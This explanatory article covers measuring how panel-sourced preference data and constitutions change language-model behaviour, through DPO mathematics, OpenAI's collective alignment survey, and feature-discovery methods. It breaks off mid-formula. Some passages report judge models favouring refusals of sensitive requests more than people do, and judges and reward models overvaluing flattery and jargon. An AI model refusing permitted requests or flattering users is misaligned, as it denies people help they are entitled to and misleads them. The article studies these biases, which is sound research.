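# Measuring how changes in preference data alter a language model's behaviour

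## Collective tuning and the question of what it changed

A language model generates an answer one word or piece of a word at a time, sampling from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of the text. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then adjust it on much smaller sets of example answers and human judgements so that it follows instructions and keeps within certain limits. Usually the developer's own staff and hired raters supply those judgements. In recent years some developers have also asked outsiders, including representative samples of a country's adults, panels spread over many countries, and groups of raters picked for their age or politics. A collectively tuned model is one whose training data or written principles come from such groups.

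Anyone who runs or takes part in such an exercise will eventually want to know what it changed. Suppose a panel of a thousand people reads a model's answers to political questions, such as whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. Most of the panel finds the answers lopsided and asks for more balance. The developer retrains the model on the panel's judgements and releases a new version a few months later. A regulator, a journalist or a panel member then asks what changed because of the panel.

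A balanced answer to the tax question from the new model would not by itself show that the panel had an effect, because the developer may have wanted that answer all along. The April edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, included a sample answer to this question. The sample has one paragraph on revenue and fairness, another on lost investment and capital flight, and no verdict. An OpenAI model could therefore have given a balanced answer that autumn without any panel's influence.

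### How a judgement becomes training

The simplest way to adjust a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each example response. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the examples. If the examples decline to take sides on immigration, the model will tend to decline too.

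Panels seldom write ideal answers, though. It is easier to ask people which of two answers they like better, and the usual unit of data is therefore the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred ("chosen") and the other as "rejected". To get from pairs to training, developers mostly rely on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

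$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. People are equally likely to pick either response if their scores are equal, and they pick the higher-scored one about 73% of the time if it leads by one point.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores from the pairs. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

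$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Read from the inside out:

- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the one that SFT produced.
- The ratio $q(y)$ compares a response's probability now with its probability under the frozen copy. The logarithm of $q(y_w)$ therefore measures how much likelier the chosen response has become since then, and the other logarithm does the same for the rejected response.
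- $\beta$ sets the scale. A small $\beta$ lets the model move a long way from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.
- The difference inside the brackets plays the part of $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\sigma$ turns it into the probability of the choice that the panel made.
- $-\log$ makes the loss large when that probability is low, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

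At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the difference rises to about 0.14 and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63.

This loss includes which response the panel preferred but not why, so if the balanced answers are also the longer ones, DPO trains the model towards length as well as balance. Each training step also pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with the same weight, so when both responses take the same stance, the pushes on that stance should mostly cancel.

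Some panels write or vote on principles instead of comparing answers. The result is a constitution, a written list of principles for judging a model's responses during training. In the standard recipe, the model drafts a response, critiques the draft against a principle, and rewrites it. The rewrites become SFT examples. A model then compares pairs of responses under the principles, and its choices are used as preference data in place of human choices.

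### Where a shift can arise or disappear

Several steps separate a participant's vote from a change in the model's answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides data creation into generating candidate responses, judging them, and converting the judgements into a form that a training algorithm can use. Any of these steps can lose what the panel wanted or introduce something nobody asked for.

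Training acts only on responses that have been generated, so if all four answers the panel sees are lopsided, the panel can only vote for the least lopsided one.

The developer then has to combine the votes. If 60% of a panel prefers answer A and 40% prefers B, the Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of about 0.41, the same as for a panel of identical people who each choose A 60% of the time. If the developer takes the majority vote first, the label records only that A beat B, and the minority's preference is lost. With principles, the equivalent decision is which ones to keep. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the cut-off for the public constitution came to 0.723 on a zero-to-one measure of agreement across opinion groups.

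Condensing the criteria people write can remove points on which they disagree. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built at OpenAI from criteria that members of the public wrote for individual prompts. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both criteria. The condensed version allows at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and none of the four for this prompt mentions religion. A model trained on the condensed list would therefore get no instruction on whether to discuss religion here, even though participants on both sides had written criteria about it.

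When a language model judges which answer is better, its own biases also enter the data. Song lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases, so the retrained model may become wordier even if no participant asked for that.

Preference training itself may change a model less than people expect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training, using questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and found that SFT caused most of the change. Stances on immigration shifted even though neither of the following SFT datasets was assembled to teach a view on it. A small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, gained 0.38 in its average probability of a neutral stance, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca,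 a synthetic set of general instructions, gained 0.01 in neutrality and 0.15 in support.

Preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used public set of pairs, then changed much less in most cases. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses in such datasets express nearly the same values, so the algorithm can learn little about values from the pairs. They conclude that preference training rarely realigns a model's values, but this needs some care because the effect also depends on the algorithm. With the same pairs, average support on the climate-change questions rose by 0.01 under DPO and by a sizeable 0.27 under SimPO, a related algorithm that doesn't use the frozen reference copy. Whether a panel's input seems to have an effect could therefore depend on the algorithm used.

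A change in a model may not be visible in use. OpenAI can steer the answers by placing system messages, instructions that the user may never see, before a conversation. The same trained model can behave differently the next day if it is given a new system message.

### The quantity sought

Since so much can happen along the way, "what changed because of the panel" needs a definition that leaves the other causes out. The natural one comes from ordinary experiments. Train two models that differ only in the input under study, and call each of them an arm. Choose a measure $m(x,y)$ that gives a number to a response, for instance 1 if the answer sets out both sides fairly and 0 if it does not. Choose a set of $N$ prompts. The effect is the average difference:

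$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A(\cdot|x)}[m(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_B(\cdot|x)}[m(x,y)]\Big)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the model with the panel's input and $\pi_B$ the model without it. The inner averages are there because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If arm A gives balanced answers 55% of the time and arm B 40%, the effect is 15 percentage points. The wider term for any difference between the outputs of two arms on the same prompts is a behavioural shift, and $\Delta$ puts a number on one aspect of it.

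The definition's usefulness depends on its three choices. Preference data from a panel that cared about politics may not change the model's answers about cooking, so if half the prompts are about cooking and the rest are about politics, the average effect will be about half the effect on the political prompts. If the model becomes both balanced and evasive, a measure of balance will not detect the evasiveness.

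"Without the panel's input" is ambiguous as well. If arm B simply skips the last round of training, $\Delta$ includes whatever any extra round would have done. If arm B trains on the same number of pairs from the developer's usual raters, $\Delta$ is the effect of asking the panel instead of those raters, which is probably what the panel's members have in mind. (Two runs on identical data also come out slightly different by chance, so a small $\Delta$ may mean nothing.)

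Few people could read enough answers to compute $m$ by hand. Bhatia and colleagues used five answers to each of 550 prompts, or 2,750 answers for every version of every model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge model, a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models, to label each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time. That is encouraging for a three-way label, but it does not show how far a judge model can be trusted to assess something as hard to define as balance.

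Two arms that give similar answers may still differ in their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Raw activations are hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few active features, $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and nearly all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. People can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that is active on hedged political statements, for example, would be worth comparing across the two arms.

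Most public claims about how models have changed rest on weaker evidence, a comparison of one product release with the next. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a February 2025 post, OpenAI reported early results showing that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system from May 2024. The company said that part of the difference might come from changes in the policy itself, but believed that most of it came from better training. That may well be right, but the comparison cannot show it, because both the model and the rules had changed. Testing the old model against the new rules would separate those two causes, but it would not show which of the many differences between the old and new models had improved the answers. Adding a panel's input would introduce another possible cause.

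### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI is the largest AI company to have tried this in public, in August 2025. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts whose ideal answer is open to dispute, ranked four candidate responses to each, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

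OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by building a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that applies the Spec to rank the same four responses. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then used two procedures to look for edits that would narrow the gaps. In an automated loop, a model proposed changes to the text and the Ranker ranked the responses again under the new wording. The loop kept a proposal if it increased agreement with the crowd. In the other procedure, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Unlike the automated loop, the researcher picked up that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. All proposals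 went to internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred others and set some aside.

One adopted edit concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, the old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the traits of an individual or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, whatever the topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news aggregator's account, reports the same change. Both also report that OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests, one for political content tailored to particular audiences and one for erotica for consenting adults.

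The next edition, the October text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), fits this account. It keeps the limit on erotica and adds an instruction to treat indirect expressions of suicidal intent as seriously as explicit ones. The April edition's section on self-harm had no such instruction. The survey probably contributed to this change, but the same revision widened the section to cover delusions and mania, which suggests that OpenAI had other reasons to reopen it. The April edition is also not a clean baseline, because OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February, and some of what it learned had gone into the Spec.

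All of these are changes to a document, and OpenAI's account of the survey includes no measurement of a model before and after the edits. The closest thing is the Ranker's agreement score in the automated loop, which tracks how one model applies a text when it ranks ready-made answers. It does not measure what a retrained ChatGPT would write. OpenAI acknowledges part of this limitation, writing that to know whether people want a proposed rule, one would have to go back and ask them about the rule and its downstream effects on behaviour. The October edition also warns that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

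There is also reason to expect some of the edits to have no effect. OpenAI sorted its proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where the principle already matched what participants wanted and only the wording was unclear. If the model already behaved in line with the clarified text, the edit could be a good response to the public and still have a $\Delta$ of zero.

Compliance tests do not show whether editing a rule changed a model's behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure whether models follow their developers' published specifications, and OpenAI runs its own evaluation, in which a grader model uses a short rubric for each prompt to decide whether a response complies with the Spec. A high score on a newly edited rule shows that the model follows the rule, but the model might also have followed it under the old text.

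In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues came closer to measuring how real models behave by scoring five of them against criteria that the survey's participants had written. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, each in a chat and a "thinking" version, and an internal GPT-5 that complies more often with harmful requests. The thinking versions satisfied more of the criteria than the chat versions did, and the internal model came last. In a follow-up study, raters preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, so the scores are a moderate guide to what people like. But they can't show whether the panel's input brought any model closer to the criteria, because no two of the five models differ only in whether that input went into their training.

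## Reading the preference data before training

Training two models that differ only in a panel's input takes time and money, and the two may behave alike. A developer can partly assess that risk beforehand by reading the preference data. Tens of thousands of pairs are too many to read carefully, so some of the reading has to be automated.

Building a preference dataset takes three separate steps: choosing the prompts, writing the responses (usually with a language model), and having raters pick between them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to distinguish two kinds of preference. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a pair, so raters can choose based on it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response they chose.

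Suppose a panel rates pairs of answers to grieving people, and every answer is secular. The panel can't show a preference for religious answers, even if most of its members have one. If each pair instead contains one religious and one secular answer, the ratings can reveal a preference, but a panel that picks each kind half the time has shown none overall.

### From pairs to named features

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF, starts with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They embed both responses in a pair and subtract one list from the other, which largely removes whatever the responses share, such as their topic.

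The difference is still 1,536 uninterpretable numbers, so Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences from the whole dataset. It has 32 features, and on average only four have a non-zero strength $f_j$ for a given pair. Each strength has a sign, so if feature 7 stands for emoji use, a positive $f_7$ means that response A has more emojis and a negative one means that B does. Sparse autoencoders for studying a model's activations often have tens of thousands of features, but they found that adding more features here mostly produced duplicates.

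To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. They do this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then reads each description alongside 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits the description better. The description whose marks correlate best with $f_j$ becomes the name, but they drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

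On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, only about five did. The names are rough, because the correlation with the autoencoder averages just 0.33, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying pairs before relying on a name.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. It is a logistic regression for each feature:

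$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(a + c_j f_j + \lambda \ell)$$

The coefficient $c_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice, $a$ is a constant, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Balanced answers tend to be longer than one-sided ones, so without the length term, the coefficient for balance could include some of the effect of length. To make $c_j$ easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more likely a response is to win when it has the feature and length stays the same.

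### What seven datasets contained

They ran this on seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some features from four of them. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early set of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, PRISM covers conversations about values with people from many countries, and LMArena comes from a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Community Alignment is a newer set from five countries.

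| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
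| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The PRISM rows are the most useful for a panel that wants political balance. PRISM's raters disliked firm opinions, but they disliked a model declining to take any position even more. These figures suggest that training on PRISM would make a model less evasive, even though its raters prefer neutrality.

Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets, so a panel's preference could disappear if another dataset in the mixture contains the opposite one.

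Movva and colleagues tested how much of the raters' behaviour these features capture by comparing them with a reward model trained on the same pairs. They used a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A developer working with data like HH-RLHF should therefore expect the trained model to learn a good deal that the features leave out.

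Another check used the reasons that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. A judge model matched 60% of these reasons to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly picked inactive features. This is decent support, given how brief many of the reasons are.

The strongest evidence that these features matter for training comes from a relabelling test. On LMArena, the feature for refusals was active mostly where one model had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy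 on other subjects did not change measurably. Only the labels had changed, so they must have caused the gain. Nobody trained a chat model on the reward model's scores to see whether its answers also became safer.

The developer may also use a judge model to extend a small panel's ratings to more pairs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* applies a similar sparse-autoencoder method to the choices of three judge models on over 27,000 pairs. The judges favoured refusals of sensitive requests more often than human raters did. Running the regression separately on the panel's labels and the judge's would show whether the judge's labels had added a preference of this kind.

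### Recovering written principles

Panel members may find a list of regression coefficients hard to discuss. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the data in sentences instead. Its method reverses the order of constitutional training, starting from the preferences and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

A language model is given one pair at a time, with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then votes on each pair under each principle, or marks the principle as not relevant to that pair. The procedure discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help predict the raters' choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the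 top few become the constitution. The test is to have a model judge pairs that weren't used to write the constitution, with only the constitution to guide it.

Findeis and colleagues deliberately made this hard by reversing every label in AlpacaEval, a set of answer pairs with human judgements, so that the right principles would go against what language models usually prefer. Using principles recovered from 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. Reversing GPT-4o's usual choices would have scored about 73%, so the principles recovered most of the pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a constitution that fails this test may be accurate but too hard for the model to apply.

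Findeis and colleagues also point out that different constitutions can reproduce the same choices about equally well. If a panel's data yields "prefer balanced answers", the members may still have had something else in mind, so it would be worth asking them.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features or principles from each on five datasets. In separate regressions, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles captured LMArena raters' dislike of refusals. However, Movva and colleagues also developed WIMHF, and narrow features that don't overlap score better on this measure. When both lists went into one regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 8 principles were significant, compared with 4 WIMHF features.

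The difference in breadth matters more for this purpose, because a broad principle such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics" is easy to agree with but predicts very little about a model's politics. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o for the reasons behind 18,319 choices on LMArena's predecessor and reduced the resulting 4,469 phrases to 21 broad categories, which covered over 89% of them. The most common category was clarity, present in 48% of the choices. Knowing this would not help a panel member predict whether the new model will discuss abortion differently.

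Unlike these two methods, WIMHF reports differences between the paired responses that did not affect the choices. This information is important when a panel seems to have had no effect.

### Tests with rewritten answers

All of these methods find correlations. If flattering answers in a dataset are also longer and better formatted, it is hard to tell whether raters responded to the flattery, the length or the formatting. An experimenter can separate their effects by changing one feature and leaving the rest of the answer alone.

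Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to contain more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

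The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time, averaged over models and features. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance.

They then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models strongly overvalued jargon, while their preference for lists matched people's well. A small preference in the data can therefore become a large one in the model, and the raw percentages are a poor guide to which preferences will grow.

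Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Commercial chat models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who checks only the reward model for flattery could therefore miss a bias introduced by a judge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried adding pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Retraining on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery, because the models had not been overvaluing either feature and the extra pairs pushed them too far against both. Running the test before adding such pairs is therefore worthwhile.

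### When the options are too alike

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied what happens when a dataset can't measure the preferences people have. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four answers. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value, one was balanced, and one was a default answer from a Llama model. They concentrated on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

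People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all the answers that 21 language models gave to the same prompts in English were secular and self-expressive. That range covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

This affects what raters see. The usual way to produce candidates is to sample several answers independently from a model. Of the sets of four answers made this way, only 15% contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. If every answer had the same 4% chance of being traditional, about 15% of sets would contain at least one traditional answer, and only about 8% of pairs would match a traditional answer with a non-traditional one. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

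Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four answers in a single reply and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although the prompt did not mention either kind.

They then tested what models could learn from each kind of data. They built three datasets using the prompts from PRISM. The first contained responses sampled independently from a single Llama model, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained contrasting candidates generated by the single Llama model. For each of the four values in turn, a GPT-4o judge labelled the pairs by picking the response closer to that value. They tuned Llama models on the results with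 SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method, and the same judge compared the tuned models' answers with those the models gave before tuning.

Tuning on independently sampled candidates gave win rates close to 50%, which is what an unchanged model would score. Tuning on contrasting candidates gave win rates of about 70 to 90%. Prompting one model for contrasting candidates also produced much better data than sampling independently from 21 different models.

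The judge applied the target value to every pair, so the labels can't explain the failure. The paired answers differed too little in that value for the model to learn it. When both answers are secular, the judge picks the one that is very slightly more traditional. DPO's effects on what the answers share mostly cancel, so the model learns largely from incidental differences in wording. SFT fails more simply, because the chosen answer is much like what the model would have written anyway. This explanation fits the small value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found in ordinary preference data.

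The experiment probably overstates what a real panel could achieve. People are less consistent than a judge following one instruction, and here the judge that labelled the data also scored the outcome. The judge's decisions matched hand-made labels 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other dimension. The comparison between datasets is still fair, since all three had the same judge.

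If a panel sees four nearly identical answers to each question, its members will still rank them, and the dataset will look complete. The labels are also likely to be noisy, a problem that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns of when pairs are too similar. If the retrained model then behaves as before, the developer may conclude that the panel was happy with the old model, even though the answers gave its members no chance to object. WIMHF's first two stages need no ratings, so an organiser can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

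Contrast between answers can also cause problems. The strong dislike of sustainability in the table comes from the Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues collected with their sampling method and which contains over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is probably not the reason. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping. The instruction to represent diverse values probably produced many such answers. A model trained on these choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it, so the answers a panel compares should differ in ways that matter for the question.

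### A prediction for two panels

Suppose panels A and B rate the same 2,000 pairs of answers to political questions, with one vote per pair from each panel. In 600 of the pairs, one answer sets out both sides and the other doesn't. Panel A chooses the balanced answer in 55% of these 600 pairs and panel B in 40%.

With 600 independent votes, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so both panels differ from an even split. If only 100 pairs had differed in balance, the margin would be about ten points, and panel A's 55% could easily be due to chance.

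To check whether the panels really differ from each other, one can add a term for the panel to the earlier regression:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(a + (c_j + \delta_{j,p}) f_j + \lambda \ell\big)$$

where $\delta_{j,p}$ is the extra weight that panel $p$ gives to feature $j$. If the term improves the fit by more than chance would, the panels weigh the feature differently. Movva and colleagues did this for demographic groups in Community Alignment and found, for example, that the weight on spiritual or cultural reflections varied with the raters' politics.

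We can therefore predict that a model trained on panel A's choices will give balanced answers more often than the starting model, and that one trained on panel B's will give them less often. The mathematics of DPO does not support predicting that the gap between the two models will be 15 percentage points.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, panel A's 55% preference for balanced answers corresponds to a score difference of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$, and panel B's 40% to about −0.41. DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of a balanced answer equals the score difference. If the starting model gives balanced answers half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-odds change by 2.0 for panel A and −4.1 for panel B. Model A would then give balanced answers 88% of the time and model B 2%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the figures would be 60% and 31%. Real training usually stops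 well before this point, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that the size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$, a training setting unrelated to either panel.

Even the predicted direction can be wrong. The 55% is an average over prompts, and panel A may have chosen the balanced response 80% of the time on taxes and 30% on abortion. If the test questions are mostly about abortion, model A could become less balanced than the starting model. The balanced responses may also have shared another quality the panel liked, such as a calmer tone, and the model may learn the tone instead.

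Regressions that test one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. For example, Panel A might like balanced answers only when they also reach a conclusion. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that features of HH-RLHF such as length or signs of refusal had weak effects on their own, but interactions between them influenced what models learned.

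The way the developer combines votes can also make two mildly different panels look like near opposites in the training data. Suppose that 101 members of each panel rate every pair, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If each member of panel A independently chooses the balanced answer with a probability of 55%, that answer wins about 84% of the pairs. If the probability is 40%, as in panel B, it wins about 2%.

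For these reasons, it is best to write down the prediction before training, including its direction, the prompts it applies to and the $\beta$ in use. If the prediction is wrong, influence scores, which estimate how much each training example changed a chosen behaviour, can help find the preference pairs responsible.

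## Training models that differ only in whose input they received

Testing a prediction about panels A and B takes at least two training runs, one on each panel's choices. Keeping everything else the same is hard, because changing who gives the input often also changes how much input there is, what it is about, and how many times the model trains on each piece.

### What to hold fixed

Both runs should start from the same model and use the same algorithm, $\beta$, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The developer should choose these settings before looking at any results. If they adjust the settings until panel A's model behaves well and then reuse them for panel B, panel A has an advantage unrelated to its members' opinions.

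The starting model affects the result even though both arms share it. If it already gives balanced answers 95% of the time, feedback from a panel that wants more balance can raise that by at most five percentage points. An effect found in a rough research model may therefore be much smaller in a polished commercial one.

The cleanest data for comparing two panels comes from having both of them rate the same pairs. The prompts, the responses and the number of pairs are then identical, and only the labels differ. A little algebra shows why this helps. For pair $i$, let $s_i$ be $+1$ if a panel chose the first response and $-1$ if it chose the second. Let $m_i$ be the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, taken as the first response minus the second. The loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta s_i m_i)$. At the start of training every $m_i$ is 0, and the gradient, which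 sets the direction of the first update, is $-\frac{\beta}{2}s_i\nabla m_i$. Averaging over $n$ pairs and subtracting panel B's gradient from panel A's gives

$$g_A - g_B = -\frac{\beta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i^A - s_i^B\big)\nabla m_i$$

Pairs on which the panels agree cancel out of the sum, so the two models start to separate only because of the pairs on which the panels disagree. This cancellation becomes approximate as the models drift apart. If each panel rates its own set of pairs, there is no cancellation, and differences in topic, length and style between the two sets also push the models apart.

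Sometimes an organiser wants the panel to bring its own questions, since choosing topics is also a form of influence. This is reasonable to study, but the resulting $\Delta$ combines the effect of the panel's topics with the effect of its judgements.

If the datasets differ in size, adjusting the training length cannot make the comparison fair. Suppose the panel supplies 2,000 pairs and the developer's usual raters supply 20,000. If each model goes through its data once, the second model gets ten times as many updates. If both get the same number of updates, the first model trains on each of its pairs ten times as often and may begin to memorise them. The simplest solution is to draw 2,000 pairs at random from the larger set. The two sets should also come from similar numbers of people, because 2,000 pairs from 50 raters reflect a narrower range of opinion than 2,000 pairs from 1,000 raters.

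Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and a random seed fixes its outcome. Giving both arms the same seed removes one difference between them, but the runs still diverge once the labels differ. Each arm therefore needs several runs with different seeds to show how much of any gap between the arms is due to chance.

### Control arms

Panel A's model on its own can be compared with several others, and each comparison answers a different question.

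| Extra arm | Its training data | What a comparison with panel A's model measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Everything the last round of training did |
| Random labels | The same pairs, labelled by coin toss | The panel's choices, apart from the effect of training on these texts at all |
| Usual raters | The same pairs, labelled by the developer's usual raters | The effect of asking the panel instead of those raters |
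| Second panel | The same pairs, labelled by new people recruited in the same way | How much depends on who happened to be on the panel |

Small samples of the same public disagree a great deal, so the second panel is worth including even though it costs as much as the first. In the earlier example, panel A chose the balanced answer in 55% of 600 pairs, with one vote per pair. If a second panel had the same 55% preference and voted independently, the two would give opposite labels on $2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45$, or 49.5%, of those pairs. Panels A and B, whose preferences were 55% and 40%, would give opposite labels on 51%. Two samples of the same public would therefore disagree nearly as often as A and B.

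Real pairs vary in how clear the choice is, which would lower both figures. The chance disagreements should largely cancel out on one chosen trait, such as balance. But two models compared on twenty traits will probably differ by luck on a few, and training a model on a second panel shows roughly how large such differences get.

### Two constitutions

Huang and colleagues worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to run what they believe was the first comparison of this sort. They changed only the principles in the model's constitution.

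The principles came from 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. An initial screening removed people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people write statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and requests that training on principles can't meet, such as keeping up with current events, 275 statements remained.

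Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

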